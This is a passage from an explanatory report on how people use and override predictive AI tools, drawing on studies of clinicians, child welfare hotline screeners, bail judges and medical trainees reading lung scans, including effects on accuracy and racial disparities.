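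Evidence on experience with tools comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease, and a patient could have more than one of these.

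Every clinician judged three cases alone and six with an AI's help. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group got selective prediction, in which a system withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and tells the user it has done so. In this study, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. The table gives the accuracy of treatment decisions for conditions on which the AI was nearly always wrong.

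| | Had used decision support at work (78 people) | Had not (181 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | 64% |
| AI's predictions shown | 52% | 52% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 61% | 55% |

Bad predictions lowered accuracy by nine percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support and by 12 among those who hadn't. When the AI withheld its predictions, prior users were as accurate as they had been without AI, but first-time users were still nine points less accurate. In these cases, first-time users also left a condition untreated in patients who had it 13 points more often than without AI, compared with two points more often for prior users. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

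The comparison can't show that experience with tools protects people from bad advice, because nobody assigned clinicians to have experience or not, and the two groups differed in other ways. Those with experience were older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Medical training alone could account for some of the difference, since bad predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points and the other clinicians' by 18.

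The estimates are also imprecise. The 61% for experienced clinicians working alone has a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 78%, and the researchers ran no significance tests on these subgroups because the study was too small. They measured experience crudely, by asking people whether they had ever used a clinical decision support tool at work, which need not have involved AI. Of the 78 who said yes, 27 said they rarely used one and three said they never did. The question didn't measure experience with the particular tool in the study, whereas the Allegheny workers had experience with the tool they were studied using.

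### What a comparison with novices would have to match

The simplest way to compare novices with experienced workers is to count how often each group disagrees with the AI, but this requires a rule for what counts as disagreement. A score of 19 clearly points towards an investigation and a score of 2 points against one, while a score of 12 doesn't imply much either way. If a researcher counts every decision on a middling score as agreement or disagreement, the totals will depend on where they draw the line and how many such cases they include.

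Similar totals can also hide large differences in which cases people dispute. Suppose experienced workers and novices each dismiss 34 of the same 100 high scores. If the novices chose at random, the two groups would both dismiss only about 12 of the same cases. They would still make the same decision in about 55 of the 100, which might look like a modest success for the training. A fair comparison would go case by case and allow for agreement by chance. It would also measure how often experienced workers agree with each other, because that limits how closely novices can be expected to match them.

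Dismissing a high score and investigating a low one should be counted separately because they carry different risks for a child. In the Allegheny records, workers investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest scores on the screen, but very few of the cases whose correct scores were lowest. Many of the low-score cases they investigated therefore probably involved families whose scores the fault had pushed down. Novices who often overruled the lowest scores in practice cases with correct scores would be unlike these workers.

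Reasons are the hardest part to match, because the same override can come from knowledge of a family feud, dislike of algorithms or concern for busy investigators. Asking people for their reasons helps, but one screener wrongly claimed never to have changed a recommendation, so researchers should also record people's judgments before and after they see the score.

Conditions at work also shape these decisions. A hotline worker can question the caller, talk to colleagues and ask a supervisor, and may worry about the next monthly meeting. A novice working from a written file has none of these options or pressures. If the two groups disagree with the AI at different rates, the cause could be the setting rather than skill, unless experienced workers also judge the practice cases under the same conditions as novices. Even a close match between the groups would show only that novices had learned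 to decide as experienced workers do, not that those decisions were good for families or fair to people of different races.

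## Do novices come to disagree with AI as experienced workers do?

The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 randomised online experiment in which Kawakami and colleagues tested training for critical use. Novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions. According to the paper's abstract, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that "resemble those of experienced workers". Their explanations showed that they had used the written narrative of each case, which the AI did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

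This result is promising because an agency can arrange a few hours of practice much more easily than a few years of experience. Kawakami and colleagues attribute it to the opportunity to practise, and the abstract doesn't identify any version of the training as better than another. The abstract also contains no figures for how closely the novices matched experienced workers, so how promising the result is depends heavily on what "resemble" means.

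In 2022, Kawakami and colleagues outlined an exercise of this kind, in which child welfare workers would combine their own judgment with the AI's predictions on real historical cases and get immediate feedback. They also recommended backward design, which means choosing the goal of the training first, then a way to measure it, and then the exercises. That order is useful here because there are several ways to measure whether novices disagree with AI as experienced workers do, and their results can differ.

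The feedback novices get in practice would also affect how to interpret any resemblance to experienced workers. If the software shows novices what experienced workers decided, they may only have learned to imitate those decisions. If it shows them what later happened to the child, or gives no feedback, a resemblance would be better evidence that they had learned to judge cases similarly, because they had no decisions to copy.

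### Thirty overrides each

Two groups can override an AI equally often but in different cases, as the earlier example of dismissed scores showed. If an experienced worker and a novice each override 30 of 100 high scores, they would make the same decision in about 58 cases by chance alone, both overriding the AI in nine and both following it in 49.

Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

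kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The chance figure here is 0.58.

| Overrides in common, out of 30 each | Same decision, out of 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −0.43 |
| 9 | 58 | 0 |
| 12 | 64 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 76 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 88 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 |

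Anyone who compared only the override rates would call all six rows a perfect match.

The benchmark for a novice is how well two experienced workers agree with each other, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If the two override the AI on only 12 of the same cases, they have little shared judgment for a novice to learn.

Kawakami and colleagues refer to patterns of disagreement, which could mean more than a single rate. A researcher could plot how often each group overrides the AI at each score to see, for example, whether novices ignore middling scores as experienced workers do. This is a better comparison than one overall rate, but it still doesn't show whether the two groups override the same reports. Out of 20 reports that score 19, each group might override six, and by chance they would have only about two in common.

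Averages can also hide differences between people. Ten novices could have a 30% override rate because each rejects three in ten high scores, or because three reject every high score and seven reject none. The first group might have learned something about the cases, while the second consists of three people who don't trust the AI and seven who never question it.

### Newer and older staff at the same hotline

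Real workers with different amounts of experience provide another way to test what "resemble" can mean. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed 28,736 reports to the Allegheny hotline from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 call screeners who handled them into three groups:

- 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the AFST arrived and at least 300 after
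- 16 junior screeners, who started after it arrived and handled at least 300
- 49 temporary screeners, meaning everyone else, who together handled about a quarter of the reports

The junior screeners had worked on hundreds of real cases, so they had far more experience than someone in an online experiment. But like the novices in the experiment, they had learned the task while seeing an AI's predictions. They therefore help answer De-Arteaga and colleagues' question of whether people who had always had the tool would be as good at correcting it.

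The table compares the groups on three measures, after adjusting for the month, the supervisor and the recorded details of each report. The first row is calculated from Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates, at roughly the average score. The last row covers reports up to July 2018 without the mandatory label.

| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation rate at a score of 13, compared with seniors | – | 6 points lower | 4 points lower |
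| Rise in the investigation rate for each extra point of score | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Rise in the investigation rate when the score on the screen was too low, compared with a correct score | 13.8 points | 14.8 points | 14.0 points |

At the same score, junior screeners sent fewer families for investigation than seniors did. Their decisions also followed the score slightly more closely, and this difference was statistically significant. Between two otherwise similar reports with scores of 1 and 20, the investigation rate would differ by about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. On the last measure, the three groups were almost the same, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

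So the junior screeners disagreed with the AI as the seniors did by some measures but not others. They investigated less often than the seniors and followed the score a little more, but were just as likely to correct for a score that was too low. The same could be true of novices after practice.

The results for temporary screeners are a reason not to rely on the second measure. Temporary screeners followed the score about as loosely as senior screeners did, with no significant difference, although many had used the tool much less. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may give more weight to their own judgment, while temporary staff may see the tool too rarely to make much use of it, but they could not test this. If this explanation is right, a novice who follows the score as loosely as a senior may have gained good judgment or may have barely learned to use the tool.

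Careless answers could have the same effect. If a junior screener tossed a coin in 27% of cases and decided as usual in the rest, the score would influence their decisions about as much as it influenced a senior's (0.73 × 1.1 ≈ 0.8). Their investigation rate would also move closer to the seniors', because the coin would send half of those cases for investigation, whereas the hotline investigated 42% of reports overall and juniors investigated a smaller share than seniors. The screener would therefore look more experienced on two of the three measures, even though their decisions would be worse.

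We can't tell from these records how much of the difference comes from experience, because senior screeners had also worked without the tool and attended the county's three-hour introduction to the model before its launch. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced staff more complex cases. The three groups had nearly identical average scores, between 13.0 and 13.3, but the records leave out details like a caller's tone of voice, so the seniors may still have handled more worrying cases.

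The result for low scores is the most relevant to training. Screeners who had never done the job without the tool corrected for low scores as much as those who had, so this skill doesn't seem to require years of work without AI. It is therefore more plausible that practice could teach it. But temporary staff made the same correction, so a novice who matches experienced workers on this measure hasn't necessarily acquired their expertise.

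### Experienced workers in another county

Experienced workers in different places also treat similar tools differently. The transcripts Wildeman and his co-authors studied come from Douglas County, Colorado, and cover 207 maltreatment reports. The county randomly assigned teams of caseworkers to meetings with or without access to a risk score from 1 to 20. Teams with access first discussed the report and made an initial decision, then looked at the score and were supposed to take it into account.

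Wildeman and his co-authors found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, which involved alleged physical abuse, the team had decided against an investigation. The score turned out to be 16, and a caseworker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out that abuse had caused the child's cuts. Overall, scores and decisions were not significantly related.

In Allegheny County, by contrast, higher scores were clearly associated with more investigations, even after Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the details of the report. A novice who largely ignored the score might therefore resemble the Colorado caseworkers but not the Allegheny screeners.

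The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Both the tool and the Colorado caseworkers considered a family's history, so scores and decisions would probably be related even if nobody looked at the score. The Colorado study may have been too small to detect that relationship. Its caseworkers were also new to the tool, whereas the Allegheny records cover more than three years of use.

The timing of the score also differed. Allegheny screeners saw it before making a recommendation, while the Colorado teams saw it after they had decided. People who have committed to a decision in front of colleagues may be reluctant to change it. Practice software that asks novices to decide before they see the AI's output could therefore make them resemble the Colorado caseworkers for reasons that have little to do with their judgment. A fair comparison would show both groups the score at the same point.

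### Reasons from the case narrative

How novices use case narratives is closer to what Kawakami and colleagues wanted to teach than how often novices override the AI. For example, a novice might override a score of 4 because they read in the narrative that a teacher has seen a six-year-old arrive hungry every day since his mother stopped taking her medication.

However, two people could write the same explanation when only one of them had used the AI's prediction critically. That person might weigh the score against the narrative and conclude that the narrative matters more. The other might decide from the narrative alone, then look at the score and think of a reason why it was different.

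When a score surprised the Colorado caseworkers, they usually speculated about the tool's flaws instead of reconsidering their decision. The researchers found no case in which the caseworkers questioned a score that matched their decision. Wildeman and his co-authors call this rationalising.

Some of these explanations may still have been right. In one case, the caseworkers thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent. The child did not stay overnight with that parent but lived part of the time with a step-parent. This is a sensible reason to doubt the score, even if they thought of it only after the decision.

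Other explanations were mistaken. The caseworkers had learned in their three hours of training that the score was calculated without the current report, and they used this fact when they disagreed with a score. They were less clear about what information the tool did use. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's history contained only a single drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

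These workers knew the job but had only just started using the tool, and they already cited missing context when they disagreed with it. Novices might cite missing context after practice because they had learned when the AI was unreliable, or because someone had told them that it couldn't read the narrative. They might also mention the narrative because it gave them more to write about than the number did.

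An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities by varying the score and the narrative separately. Some novices would see a narrative with a score of 4, and others would see the same narrative with a score of 17. If both groups made the same decisions across a range of cases, the score would not be affecting their decisions, whatever they wrote in their explanations.

The researchers could then keep the score the same and change the narrative. One version might mention that the mother had stopped taking her medication, while another repeated details of earlier reports that the score already reflected. Someone who had learned critical use should respond more to the first, because responding to the second would mean counting the same information twice. The two additions would need to be equally alarming to people who hadn't seen a score, or the novices might be responding only to the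 more serious one.

### Other ways to reach the same pattern

Novices might come to match experienced workers only because they read the narratives more carefully, so even a close match wouldn't prove that they had learned how to use the AI. A score takes a second to read and a narrative takes minutes, so a beginner may rely on the score until they learn where to find the important details in the text. Closer reading alone would change which scores they overrode and put more facts from the narratives into their explanations.

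The novices may also have grown used to the task. Someone who has never screened a report has to work out how serious an allegation must be to justify an investigation, and may settle on a consistent standard only after several cases. Being asked to explain their decisions could change the novices' behaviour too, because they may look harder for facts to cite.

Random assignment helps with only some of these problems. It makes groups that receive different training comparable at the start, so a large difference between them at the end is unlikely to be due to who was in each group. But the finding that novices came to resemble experienced workers involves two other comparisons. The first is between novices early and late in practice, who may differ for any of the reasons above. The second is between novices and experienced workers, and researchers can't randomly assign years of experience.

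A better test of practice with AI would include a group that practised on the same cases without it. Both groups would then judge new cases with the AI's predictions, and the researchers would compare their overrides case by case with those of experienced workers. If the two groups did equally well, practice with the AI would have added nothing to practice with the narratives alone. The researchers could also randomise the order of the cases, to rule out the possibility that novices overrode more scores later on because those scores were easier to doubt.

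The reason novices improve affects how a course should be designed. If they improve because they read more carefully, an agency could teach them with old case files and no AI, and the training should remain useful when the agency changes its software. If they improve because they have learned where a particular model makes mistakes, they may need new practice whenever the model changes. The AFST has changed at least twice.

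As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiment, or another study that trains novices with an AI tool and then compares their overrides with those of experienced workers. The nearest recent work, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* by Lange, Zhang and colleagues, compares two kinds of practice. People learned an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner, some with early guidance in how to use the AI's help and others at their own pace. The guided group later worked much more robustly with the AI. This suggests that how a course organises practice can matter as well as the amount, but it doesn't show whether either kind leads novices to disagree with an AI as experienced workers would.

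## Are experienced workers' disagreements with AI worth copying?

Novices who learn to override AI the way experienced workers do will pick up those workers' mistakes along with their insights. A hotline worker may reject one AI score because of what the caller said and another out of habit or prejudice. Following the AI isn't a safe alternative if the outcome it predicts also reflects prejudice.

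### Racial gaps at the Allegheny hotline

Some of the best evidence for copying experienced workers concerns race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions in Allegheny County with what would have happened if the county had followed the AFST automatically, investigating every child in the tool's high-risk group. The comparison uses reports from 2016 to 2018 that workers were free to investigate or not.

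The county later sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis*, give these figures:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The AFST alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

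Automatic decisions would have produced a gap two and a half times as wide as the workers' decisions did, though the size of that gap depends on the cutoff for investigating. If the county had automatically investigated only children with the mandatory label, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' gap.

The workers may have narrowed the gap by using what they knew about each family. GroupLens' 2022 research summary gives the example of a worker who, like the screener described earlier, ignored a ten-year-old criminal record. If old records raise Black families' scores more than white families', ignoring those records would narrow the gap.

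Random overrides would also narrow the racial gap. If workers had followed the automatic rule in 40% of cases and chosen at random in the rest, sending 38.5% of those children for investigation regardless of race, they would have investigated 50.3% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, almost exactly the real figures. A narrower gap therefore doesn't show good judgment by itself. The workers didn't override at random, though, since they followed correct scores more often than faulty ones during the tool's early technical problems.

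The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. In the original analysis, the AFST alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate, even at predicting the outcome the tool was built to predict.

### Why the tool can also reduce disparities

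A more recent study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), credits the tool with narrowing the gap. It compares decisions before and after the AFST was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Among reports that would have had the same score, the difference was 6 points.

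After the tool arrived, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, nearly half its original size. The law requires the county to investigate certain allegations whatever the score, so the researchers could use those reports as a comparison group for removals. This helped them separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same years.

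This result is compatible with the one from Cheng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. Workers using the tool can have a smaller racial gap than either the tool alone or workers alone, as the table above shows. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with automatic decisions "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

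The size of the tool's effect is less certain than its direction. In the table, the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool was introduced, but the table counts children instead of reports, covers fewer years and does not adjust for other changes. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST, although the journal that published their paper is independent of the county.

The disparity narrowed mainly among high-scoring reports, where workers had the least freedom to override the tool. Differences between individual workers also shrank. Teaching novices to decide as experienced workers did before 2016 could therefore bring back some of the disparity that the tool seems to have removed.

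### When both the workers and the target are biased

Some groups of children may face more danger than others, so investigation rates can differ even when workers treat every group equally. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Before the tool was introduced, workers were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children. A novice who copied these workers closely would learn to investigate Black children more often than similar white children.

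The outcome the tool predicts may have the same flaw. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan by Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19% of that difference, so most of it arose later in the process. Since the AFST predicts removal from home, it could predict more removals of Black children partly because officials have removed them too readily. If workers share the officials' bias, they will find the score convincing, and a teacher can't use their agreement to judge whether it is fair.

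Some critics object to scoring families for risk at all. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on earlier work arguing that risk scores direct attention to individual families and away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agency's notice. On this view, even a worker or tool that predicted foster care perfectly could be a poor guide, because the family might need housing or money rather than an investigation.

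The opposing argument is that poverty itself puts children at risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty causes maltreatment, and research suggesting that real differences in risk are a major cause of racial disparities in the system. If so, an agency that chose the workers with the smallest racial gap as teachers might choose people who overlook children in danger.

### A randomised trial of access to a score

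The studies of Allegheny rely on records, but Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, ran an experiment on real cases in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Their sample was 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score for each child that predicted foster care on the same 1-to-20 scale as the AFST. For the other households, the team saw no score, even if someone reported the same family again.

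Workers were free to ignore the score. They wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure how the children fared, which avoided judging the tool by the agency's own decisions. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions with an injury by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which did meet the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

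Access to the score may also have reduced needless investigations of Black children. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. These figures are uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Health differences between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also seemed to shrink, but these changes were not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had reported a highly significant combined result for these differences in an earlier draft, but they traced it to a software error and corrected it.

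### Using the score without following it

The workers achieved these results without following the score more closely. They were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score, and seeing the scores barely changed this. The trial shows that a score can improve decisions even when the two are only weakly related, so a weak relationship in the Douglas County transcripts doesn't necessarily mean that caseworkers ignored the tool.

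The workers seem to have used it to choose better among families with similar scores. When workers had access to it, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children whom workers decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. Nobody had intervened in those families, so this suggests workers had become better at recognising which children were safe.

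The teams' notes give some idea of how. When the score was available, teams mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", 4.3 points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left workers more time to consider how the latest call fitted with it. For example, a team that saw a score of 17 might stop searching old reports and ask whether the violent partner described in them still lived in the home. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

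The workers' training had also included examples to discourage them from deciding on the score alone. In one, a child with no history would get a low score, but the law required an investigation if the caller clearly described sexual abuse. In another, a child with a long history would get a high score, but the agency shouldn't investigate if the caller described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect. Unlike the staff in Allegheny, the workers also knew what went into the score, and that it left out the current allegation. Grimon and Mills think this clear division of information helped, but they didn't test the training separately.

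Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not the decision to override it, so the trial doesn't show that the workers' overrides were right. A team could make several bad overrides and still do better overall because the score drew its attention to other children. The closest evidence comes from children who received the highest score, 20, but whom workers chose not to investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had no access to the score, and 0.1 above when they did. Dismissing the highest score therefore seems to have been fairly safe when workers had access to it, although the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.070).

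Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, the workers with access to it did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving workers a score and letting them use their judgment, but it doesn't identify which of their decisions a novice should study.

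### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Bail judges provide the strongest evidence against copying experienced people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) covers 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

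The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes described earlier in three steps:

1. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges dealt with similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. By looking at how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges, the researchers estimated how many defendants below that score would have committed misconduct if a judge had released them all.
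2. They repeated this for a range of scores, to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step prevents strict judges from looking skilful just because they release few people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 11 such failures, the judge's choices caused two extra failures without freeing any more people.

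By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is imprecise. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. The judges detained about one defendant in six, yet the misconduct rate among those they released was slightly higher, at 15.9%.

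A course that taught new judges to override the algorithm as a typical judge did would therefore have made them worse at the job, and might also have made them less fair. In one version of a paper on bail decisions, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that recommendations for lenient treatment widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores because judges differed in how readily they followed the recommendations.

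Hotline workers may have more to contribute than these judges. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, whereas a call screener can question the caller. The law also gives bail judges a narrow goal that researchers can measure. New arrests are an imperfect measure because they depend partly on where the police look, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates.

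### What the better judges did differently

The better judges were no more experienced than the rest, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group is defined more loosely than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, because it includes every judge whom the researchers could not place in the worse group with at least 90% confidence.

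The better and weaker judges made nearly the same use of facts that the algorithm also had, such as criminal history and the current charge, but differed in their use of facts it lacked. The researchers modeled each group's habits using only the facts available to both the judges and the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so their extra information was helping. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added was making their decisions less accurate.

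For example, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people despite relevant warning signs, such as a court officer's note that the defendant might be a danger to others. Irrelevant news affected their decisions too. After a different defendant committed a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

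In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones placed more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances when deciding whether to require bail money. The weaker ones placed more weight on demographic facts, especially race.

These findings show a difficulty in teaching critical use. Both groups used knowledge that the algorithm lacked, but only one group used it well. As with the house-price prompts, learners also need to know which of the missing facts matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, teaching judges to focus on the relevant facts and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct.

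### Finding workers to learn from

An agency can't rely on seniority to decide which workers its novices should copy. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation, whether or not the county investigated. So a screener can work for ten years and get very little evidence about which of their overrides were mistakes.

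How often people override an AI isn't a reliable guide to whose disagreements are worth copying either, and an agency that chose the staff who override it most or least often could easily choose badly. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode an algorithm more often ended up with worse employees. The bail judges showed no such relationship.

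Past results are more useful. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse. Skill at overriding the algorithm is therefore partly stable, and records can reveal it.

But a court can use records to identify a group of good decision-makers more reliably than an individual one. The average judge in the study released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, luck alone would typically move a judge's result by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and the better group beat the algorithm by only 1.5 points on average. To be reasonably sure that a given judge had an advantage of that size, a court would need outcomes for about 2,400 released defendants, nearly five times the average.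 If it appointed the judge with the best record as its teacher, it would probably be selecting for luck as well as skill.

The agency would do better to pick a group of workers who did well on older cases and check that the group also did well on newer ones. It could then look for habits that these workers share and weaker colleagues lack. Novices would learn those habits instead of one person's decisions, which would include that person's quirks.

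This method needs comparable cases and an outcome worth measuring, and a child welfare hotline may have neither. Experienced staff may get harder cases, which would make good workers look worse than they are. Outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial, avoid some of the bias in foster care decisions. But serious injuries are rare, so they would be of little use for judging any single worker.

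It may sometimes be more practical to select good overrides than good workers. Several experienced workers could judge the same closed case separately, each recording a decision before and after seeing the tool's score. An override would become a teaching example only if most of them agreed with it and could name a relevant fact that the tool lacked, and if no later evidence contradicted it. Overrides made only to spare busy investigators would not qualify.

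Even if the experienced workers agreed, they could all share a bias. The agency could check for this by giving some of them the same file with the family's race changed. It should also keep some cases the workers disagreed on and show novices the reasons on each side, because a single approved answer would give novices false confidence.

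## Does practising with AI build a novice's own skill?

A novice can suspect that an AI is wrong and still not have a better answer. Experienced workers make mistakes when they override a tool, but they can draw on years of doing the job. Novices have to learn the job and the tool at the same time, so it matters whether practising with an AI helps or hinders them in building their own skill.

The usual measure of a novice's own skill is unaided performance, or how well they do the task without the AI. In a yes-or-no task, this is closely tied to disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong, because rejecting a wrong recommendation means getting the case right.

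### Learning to read lung scans

Two experiments at a teaching hospital in China tested this with a real diagnostic tool. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, taught 576 medical trainees to judge from CT scans whether a nodule, a small growth in the lung, was cancerous. (This is a different team from the one behind the logic-question tutorial.) The trainees were about 23 on average and new to reading scans, although some had used diagnostic AI before. They went through three stages:

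1. a one-hour lecture on lung disease and CT scans
2. a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, with or without the AI's output
3. a test in which they called 30 new scans benign or malignant, again with or without the AI

The AI outlined the nodule in green, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and location. Half of the 30 scans showed cancer, which surgery had confirmed. The nodules in the other half had not changed significantly in three years. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers warned trainees that the AI could be wrong. They also gave the top 3% of performers a prize worth about $29.

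The first study randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the test | Accuracy | Cancers missed | Benign scans called cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 21% | 43% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 29% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 25% | 33% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 17% | 21% |

The third row is the evidence of learning, because those trainees took the test without AI. They scored 3.2 points higher than trainees who had never seen the AI's output. The difference was statistically significant, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about six points.

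Trainees who had the AI only during the test raised fewer false alarms but missed significantly more cancers, which is worse for patients overall. Those who had it during both practice and the test avoided this. According to the paper's discussion, they missed fewer cancers than trainees without any AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Accepting good advice, rejecting bad

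Trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop made better use of it in the test, but only when it was right. They went against correct advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for trainees seeing the AI's output for the first time. The two groups went against wrong advice about equally often (65.5% and 66.7%), so the whole 5.8-point advantage in accuracy came from accepting more correct advice. Someone who copied the AI on every scan would have scored 83.3%, higher than any group's average.

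He, Li and colleagues offer a second analysis in which workshop training did seem to help people reject bad advice, but their first analysis is more convincing. In the second, they counted the AI as recommending "malignant" only when it gave a probability of at least 95%, which raised the AI's errors from five to 13. At least eight of these 13 scans must show cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw 80% and called the nodule malignant would count as having rejected the AI, although most people would say the trainee had agreed with it.

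So there is no clear sign that the extra skill helped trainees catch the AI's mistakes. But the gain was small, at three points, and five scans are too few to rule out a benefit. The trainees still got about two-thirds of those scans right despite seeing a wrong prediction.

The training also brought trainees' confidence closer to their accuracy. The average gap between the two was 13.6 percentage points for trainees who had no AI at either stage, 10.2 for those who had AI only in the workshop, and 6.2 for those who had it throughout.

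### Taking the AI away

The second study, with 240 different trainees, tested how well they judged scans once they no longer had the AI. One group never had it. Another had an ordinary workshop, then used the AI for the first 15 scans of the test but not afterwards. The third used a reduced version in the workshop, which showed only the outline and the probability, and took the whole test without it. On the last 15 scans, which all three groups judged without AI, they scored 77.8%, 87.7% and 82.4% respectively. Both gains over the first group were statistically significant.

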